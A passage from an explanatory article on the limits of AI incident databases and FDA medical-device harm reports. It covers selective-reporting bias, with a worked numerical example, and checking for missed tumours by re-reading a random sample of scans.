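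A rise in entries may also reflect growing use, as with the posts on X. Incident databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does. A hospital buying a transcription tool can look up how similar tools have failed and test for those problems, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much that the list is incomplete.

### Reports of harm from medical devices

AI medical devices have a more formal reporting system. American manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals have narrower duties, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports but warns that they can't be used on their own to calculate how often a device causes harm.

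In *More than algorithms* (2023), David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. Patients suffered harm in about 43 of the reports (16%). Another 66% described hazards that could have caused harm. Problems with the data going into the device, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events.

These percentages describe the reports, not the use of the devices. As with the incidents on X, nobody knows how many times people used the devices or what share of the harm they reported.

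Selective reporting can also distort comparisons within the data. Lyell and colleagues found that 93% of the events involved a problem with the device and 7% a problem with how people used it, but that problems with use were about four times as likely to involve harm. People's mistakes may be more dangerous, but staff may also be reluctant to report their own mistakes unless a patient gets hurt.

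Suppose there are 1,000 device faults and 1,000 user mistakes, and 10% of each cause harm. Staff report half of all the harmful events, 30% of the harmless device faults and 5% of their own harmless mistakes. About 16% of the reported device faults and 53% of the reported user mistakes will then have caused harm. User mistakes will look more than three times as dangerous as device faults, although the two are equally dangerous.

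The reports also leave out failures that nobody notices. If software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the patient may not find out for a year, and the doctor who finds it may not trace the delay to the software. A hospital can look for such errors by having radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans the software marked as clear. If they find no missed tumours in 3,000 scans, probably fewer than 0.1% of the scans the software clears contain one. The radiologists may overlook some of the same tumours, but the hospital knows how many scans it checked.
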